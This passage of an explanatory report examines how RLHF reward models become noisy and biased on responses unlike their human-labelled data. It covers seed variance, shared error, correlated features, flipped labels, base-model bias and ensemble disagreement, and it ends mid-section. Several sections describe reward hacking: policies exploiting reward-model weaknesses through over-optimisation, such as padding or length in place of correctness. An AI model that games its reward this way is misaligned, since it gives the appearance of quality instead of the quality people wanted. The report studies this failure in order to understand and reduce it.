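# Reward model errors outside the human-labelled data, and the noise they add to preference-based training

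## How a reward model is trained on human comparisons and then used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers build one when they want to train a language model towards something no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit the reward model to many thousands of those choices. The reward model then scores the output of the language model being trained, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

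Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the modern form of training on human comparisons to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text summaries in 2020. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022, then used the same method, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

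Developers now mostly use automatic checks instead of a reward model where a program can run unit tests or compare a maths answer with the known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time. Most open-ended requests are hard to check this way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts while varying the prompts and the source of reward. With an automatic check, the quality of open-ended conversation stayed low whatever the prompts were, and it improved only with a reward model.

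Some developers use other kinds of judge in the reward model's role. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and, for tasks without a checkable answer, a reasoning model that estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. Another approach has a language model judge a response on each criterion in an explicit rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Developers therefore use learned scores mainly where they have no easy independent way to check them, which makes errors in those scores hard to notice.

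### From comparisons to scores

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then sample several responses to each prompt from such models and ask annotators to compare them. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that shuffling them into the data as separate examples makes the reward model overfit. InstructGPT's developers instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged over them. Because of this overlap, the number of distinct prompts is often a better measure of a dataset's coverage than the number of comparisons.

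The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the final layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the whole text (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA).

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

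$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula has room for disagreement among annotators: at a gap of 1 it expects 27 choices in 100 to go the other way.

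Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which comes to 0.31 if the chosen response already scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The pull on the gap equals $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, so it falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to about 0.05 at a gap of 3, and pairs that the model already orders well soon stop mattering. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data, again to avoid overfitting. The reasoning judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* learns from pairs with a similar loss, so much of what follows applies to it too.

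This loss doesn't fix the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the difference $r(A) - r(B)$ or any of the predicted probabilities. The developers could add a different constant for each prompt and the probabilities would still be the same. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. One reward model might score most answers to a cookery question around 6 and most answers to a tax question around −2, while another that fits the labels equally well does the reverse. A score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

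The size of the gaps is another matter. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which the labels can contradict.

### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

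The arbitrary zero point can cause problems when a method ranks raw scores across prompts, because any such ranking depends partly on constants that the labels don't determine. Lambert gives an example with scores for five prompts, each with four responses. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one winner per prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall gives two winners from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Adding 0.5 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would fit the comparisons equally well and leave the per-prompt winners the same, but the fifth prompt would then take at least three of the five places in the overall selection.

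Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the KL divergence multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's responses, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It grows fast when the policy often produces text that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would almost never produce.

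In each training step, the policy responds to a sampled batch of prompts and the reward model scores the responses. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, and makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. This kind of baseline also removes the arbitrary constant from the scores, since the constant is the same for every response to that prompt.

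The objective has an exact solution, which no real training run quite reaches but which shows what the optimiser is aiming for:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Scores enter the formula through an exponent, where they are divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly scored rival by $e^{5}$, or about 150. With $\beta = 1$, the same mistake multiplies them by only 1.6. The effect is the same whether the extra half-point is deserved or mistaken. Liu and colleagues justify the KL penalty on the grounds that, without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. If training goes far enough, the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned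 score than on tasks with automatic checks, where many recipes now omit it, according to Lambert.

### Fixed labels and a moving policy

In the 2017 Atari work, the reward predictor kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. *Where and What to Reward?* says that developers of language models usually train the reward model once on a large set of comparisons, then use it to score every response during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The policy wrote new responses to these prompts, so the reward model scored text that no annotator had compared.

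Early in training, the reward model may not have to generalise far, because the policy still writes much like the models whose responses the annotators read. Each update then moves the policy towards responses that scored well, some because they are better and others because the reward model overrated them. The policy can therefore move out of distribution, away from responses like those in the labelled comparisons, and it tends to move towards responses that the reward model overrates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model and the share of benchmark pairs it ranks correctly, can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those of the current policy.

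### Three quantities called variance

Papers on this subject use the word "variance" for at least three things, and advice about one of them can be wrong for another.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier variance | The prompt and the response | The reward model, retrained on the same labels, or the judgement, repeated |
| Score spread | The prompt, the policy and the reward model | The response that the policy writes |
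| Gradient variance | The policy and the reward model | The batch of prompts and responses that happens to come up |

Verifier variance is the noise in the score itself. A reward model retrained with another random seed gives the same response a somewhat different score, even after the arbitrary constant is removed. A language model acting as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same response if it samples its answers at random.

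Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores "reward variance". It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. If every response to a prompt scores about the same, the policy can learn almost nothing from the scores, however accurately they rank the responses. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies this variance by 100, so comparing the reward variance of different models makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

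Gradient variance comes from sampling. Each update estimates the best direction of change from a limited batch of responses, and a different batch would have given a somewhat different direction. Using a baseline or a larger batch reduces this noise without changing the average direction.

A larger batch does not reduce verifier variance between retrained reward models. A training run normally uses one reward model, which gives the same response the same score at every step. If its random seed left it overrating answers that open with a compliment, it will reward the policy for those openings in every batch. This error does not average out, as the word "noise" might suggest it would. Repeated calls do average out the randomness of a judge that samples its verdicts.

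### Shared error

Retraining reveals only part of what is wrong with a score. Write $r_s$ for the score from the reward model with seed $s$, $\bar r$ for the average over many retrained models, and $r^{*}$ for the gold reward, the true quality that the scores should track. Then

$$r_s - r^{*} \;=\; (r_s - \bar r) \;+\; (\bar r - r^{*})$$

The first bracketed term varies between seeds, and its mean square is the verifier variance. The second is the shared error, which is the same for every retrained model.

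Suppose five retrained models score one response at 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2, each relative to that model's average score for the prompt, while the true value is 0.5. Their mean is 1.2 and their variance is about 0.45. If we treat these five as the full set of models, their shared error is 0.7. The average squared error of a single model is 0.45 + 0.7², or 0.94, and slightly over half of that would remain after averaging all five. If all five scores had been between 1.1 and 1.3, the models would have looked reliable, but their mean would still have been about 0.7 too high.

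Shared error can come from the annotators, from the pretrained network that all the copies start from, or from which comparisons the developers happened to collect. For example, if annotators tend to favour agreeable answers over accurate ones, each retrained model learns that preference from the same labels. The last source makes the term easy to confuse with a standard distinction, which Lambert also uses, between approximation error (the model cannot represent the preferences) and estimation error (it overfits the data it has). A quirk of one particular set of labels is estimation error, but this report counts it as shared error because retraining on those labels reproduces it every time.

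An automatic check can have the same fault. A unit test that misses a bug passes the faulty program on every run, so its verifier variance is zero and all of its error is shared.

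## Why scores become noisy where labels are few

A set of comparisons determines some score gaps quite precisely and others hardly at all. The reward model's gaps should be reliable for pairs that differ by a sentence or two if annotators have often judged such pairs. If they have hardly ever judged a response ten times longer than its rival, the gap for such a pair depends largely on chance. A reward model small enough to work out by hand shows how large this chance error can be.

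### A reward model with one feature

Suppose the reward model measures some features of a response and adds them up with weights:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ is the list of weights. The last layer of a real reward model has this form, with thousands of features that the network computes from the text. The score gap between two responses is $w^\top \Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between their features. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting this model to comparisons is logistic regression on those differences, so the standard results about its errors apply.

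Each comparison adds the quantity

$$\sigma(\text{gap})\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

to a matrix $H$, the Fisher information, which measures how tightly the labels constrain the weights in each direction. With enough labels, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with covariance $H^{-1}$. For a new pair of responses with feature difference $\Delta\phi$, the variance of the predicted gap is therefore about

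$$\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1} \Delta\phi$$

Extra labels make $H$ larger and this variance smaller. The variance is large when the new pair differs in a direction that the labels barely cover, because $H$ is small there.

Suppose the only feature is the number of bullet points, and the developers have 400 comparisons between responses that differ by one bullet point. The annotators split nearly evenly, so $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is about 0.25 for each comparison and $H$ is about 400 × 0.25 = 100. The weight then has a variance of about 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. For another pair that differs by one bullet point, an error of 0.1 only turns a predicted 50% into 52.5%. For a pair that differs by 20, the standard deviation of the score difference is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and an error of that size turns 50% into 88%. If the fitted weight is 0.1 too high, a policy can gain 2 points of undeserved score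 by adding 20 bullet points.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces the noise slowly. It would take 400 times as many, or 160,000, to bring the standard deviation for the 20-point pair down to 0.1. But information grows with the square of the feature difference, so one near-even comparison between responses that differ by 20 contributes as much as the original 400 combined. This only works while the outcome is uncertain. If the true weight were 0.5, a difference of 20 would make a gap of 10, and practically every annotator would pick the same response. The comparison would then add about 0.02 to $H$, less than the 0.24 from a difference of 1. Liu and colleagues describe the informative comparisons as those with a large feature difference and a probability not too close to 0 or 1.

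The variance in the formula describes how the fit would vary if annotators judged the same pairs afresh. When a linear model is instead retrained to the very end on the existing labels, it usually returns to the same single best fit, so its verifier variance is zero and any error from unlucky labels counts as shared error. Real reward models stop training earlier, and $H$ also shows how far from the best fit they can end up with little increase in loss. In the bullet-point case, moving the weight 0.1 away from the best fit raises the total loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, which is 0.00125 per comparison on a loss of about 0.69. Two training runs could have weights 0.1 apart without anyone noticing from the loss, and they would disagree by 2 points about the response with 20 extra bullet points.

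A reward model can fit the labels well and still produce a bad policy. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that when the true reward is linear, the usual estimate of it converges, but a policy trained on that estimate can fail. A deliberately pessimistic estimate gives better policies, provided the data have enough coverage. Pessimism helps because training pushes the policy toward high scores, and where coverage is thin, the highest scores tend to be overestimates.

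### Features that always move together

Suppose the reward model now has two features, correctness and length, which are equal in every labelled response. Some responses are (0, 0), some are (1, 1) and some are (2, 2), so the longer response is always the more correct one. When two labelled responses differ by 1 on both features, their scores differ by the sum of the two weights. The labels determine that sum, say 2, but not the individual weights.

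Three retrained models might divide it like this:

| Weights (correctness, length) | Score of a familiar response (1, 1) | Score of a wrong, long response (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

All three models score a (0, 0) response at 0, so their other scores are comparable. They fit every label equally well and would have the same accuracy on any held-out comparisons of the same kind. Their scores differ only on responses that are long but incorrect or short but correct, and a policy rewarded for length will soon write a long, incorrect one.

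If only correctness matters, the true score of the wrong, long response is 0. The three models' scores have a variance of 6 and a shared error of 3, and averaging them would remove only the variance. The models' disagreement is a sign that the scores may be wrong, but they disagree only because their training runs started from different weights. If every run started from (0, 0), each update would change both weights equally, because every labelled pair differs equally on both features. All the runs would then end at (1, 1) and give the response a score of 3, with no variance and the same shared error.

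A million more comparisons in which length and correctness move together wouldn't help, because $H$ would still contain no information about the difference between the weights. Comparisons in which the two features don't move together help quickly. Once the sum of the weights is known, 100 comparisons between a (1, 1) response and a (0, 3) response would reduce the standard deviation of the long response's score to about 0.3.

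Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation is enough to make their separate weights hard to estimate. If the differences in length and correctness between paired responses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, comparisons in which either response is about equally likely to be preferred give 39 times as much information about the sum of the two weights as about the difference between them.

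### Few labels, short training and random seeds

Preference datasets are tiny compared with the text that language models train on. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put the typical size at hundreds of thousands of pairs. With fewer than a couple of thousand pairs, a reward model may barely do better than guessing. They attribute the disagreement between reward models partly to the small datasets and partly to the randomness of training in small batches for only a few passes.

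Short training matters because training on the labels corrects a random starting point faster in some directions than in others. With plain gradient descent, the fraction of the starting error left after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is $(1-\eta h)^t$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and comes from the same information that makes up $H$. The starting error soon disappears in well-covered directions, but almost all of it remains where $h$ is close to zero, so the random seed still affects the final scores.

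Banerjee and colleagues' experiment is close to a test of the linear model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze it and trained ten scoring layers in parallel on its 2,048 features. The variance of a response's score across the ten layers ranged from 3 to 14, depending on the response. Constant offsets between layers could explain some of that variance, so they also checked the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which also varied substantially.

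They call these ten independently trained reward models, but all ten layers share one network and therefore one $\phi$. They also trained the layers together for only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Their optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 2,060 steps could shift it by about 0.02 at most. Layers of this size commonly start from random weights of about that magnitude, so much of the disagreement is probably left over from the random start, and longer training would have reduced it. On the other hand, ten separately trained networks could also disagree because their features differ, which this set-up rules out.

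### Wrong labels and divided annotators

Many labels are wrong, or at least contradict what most people would choose. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reproduces earlier estimates of their share in open datasets: 21% to 27% for a set of Reddit summaries, about 35% for WebGPT's comparisons of answers written with web search, and 36% to 42% for SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

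If 30% of labels flip at random, a pair that annotators would have decided 88 to 12 comes out at about 65 to 35, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2 to 0.63. The better response would still score higher with unlimited labels, but the order is much less reliable when labels are limited. Small gaps shrink to 40% of their true size while the scatter in the fitted weights stays about the same, so measuring these gaps with the same relative precision takes about six times as many comparisons.

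To test how flipped labels affect a policy, Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models with 3 billion parameters, one with 30% of the labels flipped and one with none flipped, and ran reinforcement learning against each. They used a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project as a proxy for the gold reward. The policy trained against the flipped-label model had a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the other policy. Its gold score fell late in training, and it moved further from its starting point in KL divergence.

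The two win rates add up to more than 100%, so the policies didn't compete directly. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues count wins against reference answers from the fine-tuning data, with GPT-4 as judge, and they probably did the same here. "Clean" probably means only that they added no label flips. They put the existing noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the dataset they used for their main reinforcement learning experiments, at 20% to 30%. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 40%, not 55%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes.

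This damage may barely show in accuracy. In the same paper, an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored 68.1% on held-out comparisons with no added flips, 66.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 60.0% with 40%. On RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, its score fell by only 2 points with 40% flipped. The score of a reward model trained on Skywork, a more carefully filtered dataset, fell from 83.9% to 60.6% there. The drop for HH-RLHF may be small partly because its labels were less informative to begin with.

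Annotator error is a different problem from divided opinion. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model it, in which each annotator has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the gap in reward between two responses, so a careless annotator chooses as if the responses were closer in quality than they are. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) On a near-even pair, the information in a label scales with $\beta^2$, so an annotator with half the usual reliability contributes about a quarter as much, even when the developers know who is careless. If they ignore differences in reliability, the estimated rewards can be biased.

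When annotators want opposite things, more reliable labels don't help. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, a reward model with a single weight on length will learn a weight near zero. More labels only make that estimate more precise, and the compromise still suits neither group.

### The base model

A reward model gets its features and starting point from a pretrained network, so that network's influence should be strongest where labels are scarce. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of 494 million to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small preference dataset and tuning the learning rate for each. At the time, half of the leading entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model. Replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size improved the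 benchmark score by 3% to 14%, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better.

A base model's prior training matters about as much as its family. A reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version fine-tuned on example answers scored 84.2. Reward models built on later checkpoints of that version scored lower, at 81.6 after preference training and 80.2 after subsequent reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In the benchmark's hard chat category, the reward model built on the raw base was 53.7% accurate and the one built on the fine-tuned version was 70.8% accurate, so the two must rank at least 17% of the pairs differently, although they learned from the same comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change these results.

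Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

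Llama and Gemma reward models were trained on identical data with identical settings to see whether labels would remove the difference between them. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Other runs, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, suggested that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another group kept a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

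The linear model offers a plausible explanation. Few annotators compare one-word answers to grand questions, so the labels do little to constrain the direction that separates "love" from "freedom", and the reward model keeps the base model's starting preference. One-word answers are an extreme test, and the effect on ordinary responses could be smaller. Retraining on the same base with new seeds would be a poor way to find this kind of error, which Christian and colleagues distinguish from the quirks of individual seeds because it recurs across a whole model family.

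### From labelled responses to the policy's own

In training, the unfamiliar responses come from the policy itself. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error without assuming a linear reward. They compare the result a developer measures, which is the average learned score minus the KL penalty on a sample of prompts, with the result under the gold reward and the exact penalty. With high probability, the difference is at most

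$$\text{sampling error} \;+\; C\sqrt{L} \;+\; \text{clipping error}$$

The sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and responses to measure the policy. It has nothing to do with how many comparisons trained the reward model. The clipping error arises because developers often cap extreme values in the KL penalty to keep training stable. Errors in the reward model itself all fall under the middle term, which Tang and colleagues call reward shift. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on responses like the labelled ones, and $C$ measures how far the policy's responses have moved away from those:

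$$C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, D_{\text{labelled}})}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is large when the policy often produces things that were rare among the labelled responses.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except those in one padded style, which it scores 1 point too high. The style makes up 1% of the labelled responses, so $L$ is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. If the policy uses the style in half its responses, $C$ is about 5 and the bound is 0.5. The policy's average score is also 0.5 too high, so the bound is almost exact here. Measuring on ten times as many prompts would reduce the sampling error by about two thirds but would not reduce this 0.5 error.

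Separating the terms shows what each kind of additional data can fix. More evaluation prompts make the measured reward more precise but don't correct the reward model's errors. More comparisons on familiar responses can lower $L$, while comparisons on the current policy's responses can also lower $C$. Tang and colleagues split $C$ into one factor for prompts that differ from the labelled prompts and another for a policy that has moved away from the models that wrote the labelled responses. For example, a developer who collected labels on homework questions but trains on legal ones has a prompt mismatch even before the policy changes.

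The bound is much less useful for calculating the error. $L$ depends on the gold reward, which nobody can observe directly, and Tang and colleagues give no rule for how many labels to collect. $C$ also grows very fast. If the prompts are the same and the labelled responses came from the starting policy, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 148 at a KL divergence of 10 nats. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the typical error on familiar responses is below 0.007.

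If the policy writes something that could never have appeared among the labelled responses, $C$ is infinite. Under the linear formula, the variance of such a response can still be small, provided the response differs from familiar ones only in directions that the labels cover well. The results differ because the linear formula assumes that the features capture everything that matters, while Tang and colleagues' bound assumes nothing about how a reward model generalises.

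### Where the linear picture stops

Some methods for real reward models rely on that assumption. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats the network's final internal representation as $\phi$ and uses it to estimate the uncertainty of each score. The uncertainty is higher for responses whose representations are unlike those in the preference data, and the method penalises this uncertainty during policy training. The calculation needs only one reward model.

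A calculation that holds $\phi$ fixed is an approximation. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the weights and may differ between seeds, which adds variance that the calculation leaves out. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks. The textbook results also work best when the comparisons are independent and come from a fixed design, but developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones.

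When there are fewer comparisons than features, $H$ contains no information in some directions, and the formula gives infinite variance there. Even with many more comparisons than features, $H$ may contain almost no information in some directions. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, which amounts to assuming that weights are small unless the labels provide evidence otherwise. The size of that constant then largely determines the reported uncertainty in directions where the labels provide little or no information.

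Errors are harder to detect when the network maps an unfamiliar response to familiar features. Suppose the representation encodes that an answer is confident and well organised but barely encodes that its citations are invented. The feature vector then resembles that of a good answer, $\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1}\Delta\phi$ is small, and the reward model gives a high score with low estimated variance. Comparing retrained networks would reveal the error only if some of them had learned to represent the citations differently.

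## Measuring how much scores differ between retrained reward models

Developers measure verifier variance by training the reward model several times on the same labels and comparing the scores. Each run uses a new random seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training comparisons. The measurement has to include the policy's responses, because reward models that give similar scores to labelled responses can give very different scores to the policy's.

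### The procedure

1. Train M reward models with different seeds. Five is a common number.
2. Collect two sets of responses: labelled comparisons held out of training, and several responses per prompt sampled from the current policy. Score every response with every model.
3. For each model and prompt, subtract the model's average score over that prompt's responses. This removes the arbitrary constant.
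4. For each pair of responses A and B to the same prompt, compute the gap $g_m = r_m(A) - r_m(B)$ under every model $m$, then the variance of the gaps across models.
5. Measure rank agreement, either as the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of the same responses or as how often two models pick the same best response.

With $\bar g$ for the mean gap, the variance in step 4 is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(g_m - \bar g)^2$$

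The constant cancels out of the gaps, so step 3 doesn't affect them, but it matters a great deal for the scores of single responses. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared ten reward models that score responses from 1 to 20. The median variance of a preferred response's raw score was between 3.8 and 5.1 on each of four test sets, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. But the variance of the gap between preferred and rejected scores averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts, where the standard deviation was 0.3. On the reasoning prompts, nearly all the apparent disagreement came from constants that don't affect any ranking.

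Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that giving every model the same overall mean and scale doesn't solve this, because the constants differ from prompt to prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with the constants during training instead, by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls each prompt's scores towards zero. They needed the penalty because the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero point.

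Repeating the training with one fixed seed is a useful control, since computing systems can also introduce randomness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five reward model runs with different seeds and five more with the same seed, all scored on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. Between seeds, the overall score varied by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score on one domain varied by 0.072. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so it can change little even when one of them changes a lot.

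Five models give only a rough estimate of how much the score gap between a single pair of responses varies across retrained models. If the gaps are normally distributed, the measured standard deviation will fall between about 0.35 and 1.7 times the true one 95% of the time. With ten models, the range is about 0.55 to 1.45. Averaging over many pairs gives a much steadier estimate, which is good enough to compare labelled responses with the policy's responses. However, every pair is scored by the same five models, so another five seeds could shift the whole average.

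### A worked case

Suppose the gap between two of the policy's responses averages 1 across retrained models, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gaps are normally distributed, the chance that a newly trained model puts the responses in the opposite order is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0-1}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two newly trained models would contradict each other about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). For a labelled pair with the same mean gap but a standard deviation of 0.5, a new model would reverse the order only 2% of the time.

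A developer with only one reward model can't see this variation. A model one standard deviation above the mean gives a score gap of 3, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 95% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 2/√5, or 0.89, and the chance of a reversed ranking to 13%. Averaging 20 models reduces that chance to about 1%.

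The 31% is the chance that another seed would reverse the order, which can be very different from the chance that the order is wrong. If a shared error added 2 to every model's gap, the true gap would be −1. The 31% of models that reversed the order would then be correct, and averaging over more models would make the average more likely to give the wrong order.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

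In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ran the experiment that started this line of research. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for every size and task.

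In the first of three tasks, TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts. The second, helpfulness, uses human comparisons of replies from a chat assistant. In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy summarises news articles and is rewarded for summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models for XSum/NLI were trained on labels for single examples, so their scores have no arbitrary constant.

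The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes. The researchers also sampled 16 responses per prompt from a policy and scored them with each reward model. The table gives the share of prompts on which two models scored the same response highest. Two models picking at random would agree on 6% of prompts.

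| Reward model size | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time in every case. Larger reward models were more accurate, but among those that shared a pretraining seed, larger models agreed with each other less often than smaller ones did.

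Choosing a different response may matter little if the top few are nearly tied, and the scores that models gave each other's choices show how much it matters. On TL;DR, a random summary scored 0.67 on average with the largest reward models. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 with the model that chose it, 2.63 with models that had the same pretraining and 2.35 with models that had different pretraining. The gain over a random summary was therefore about 76% as large with differently pretrained models as with the model that made the choice. The percentage was the same for the best of 2.

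If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.76 between the two models' scores would produce a constant share like this. That correlation also implies that two such models should agree on the better of two summaries about 77% of the time, and they agreed 78% of the time. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the score spread on each prompt is specific to one model. For models that share their pretraining, the fraction is about a tenth, so repeating only the fine-tuning misses more than half of the disagreement that a new pretraining seed would reveal.

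Agreement between reward models fell further as the policy trained. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining.

Part of that decline may instead occur because a policy often starts to write more uniform responses during training, and nearly equal responses are harder to rank consistently. Suppose the variance shared by all the models is 0.76 and each model's own error has a variance of 0.24. If the responses become so alike that the shared variance drops to 0.24, the correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.5 even though the errors are no larger. Recording the variance of the gaps alongside the rank correlation distinguishes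 the two explanations.

### What averaging gained

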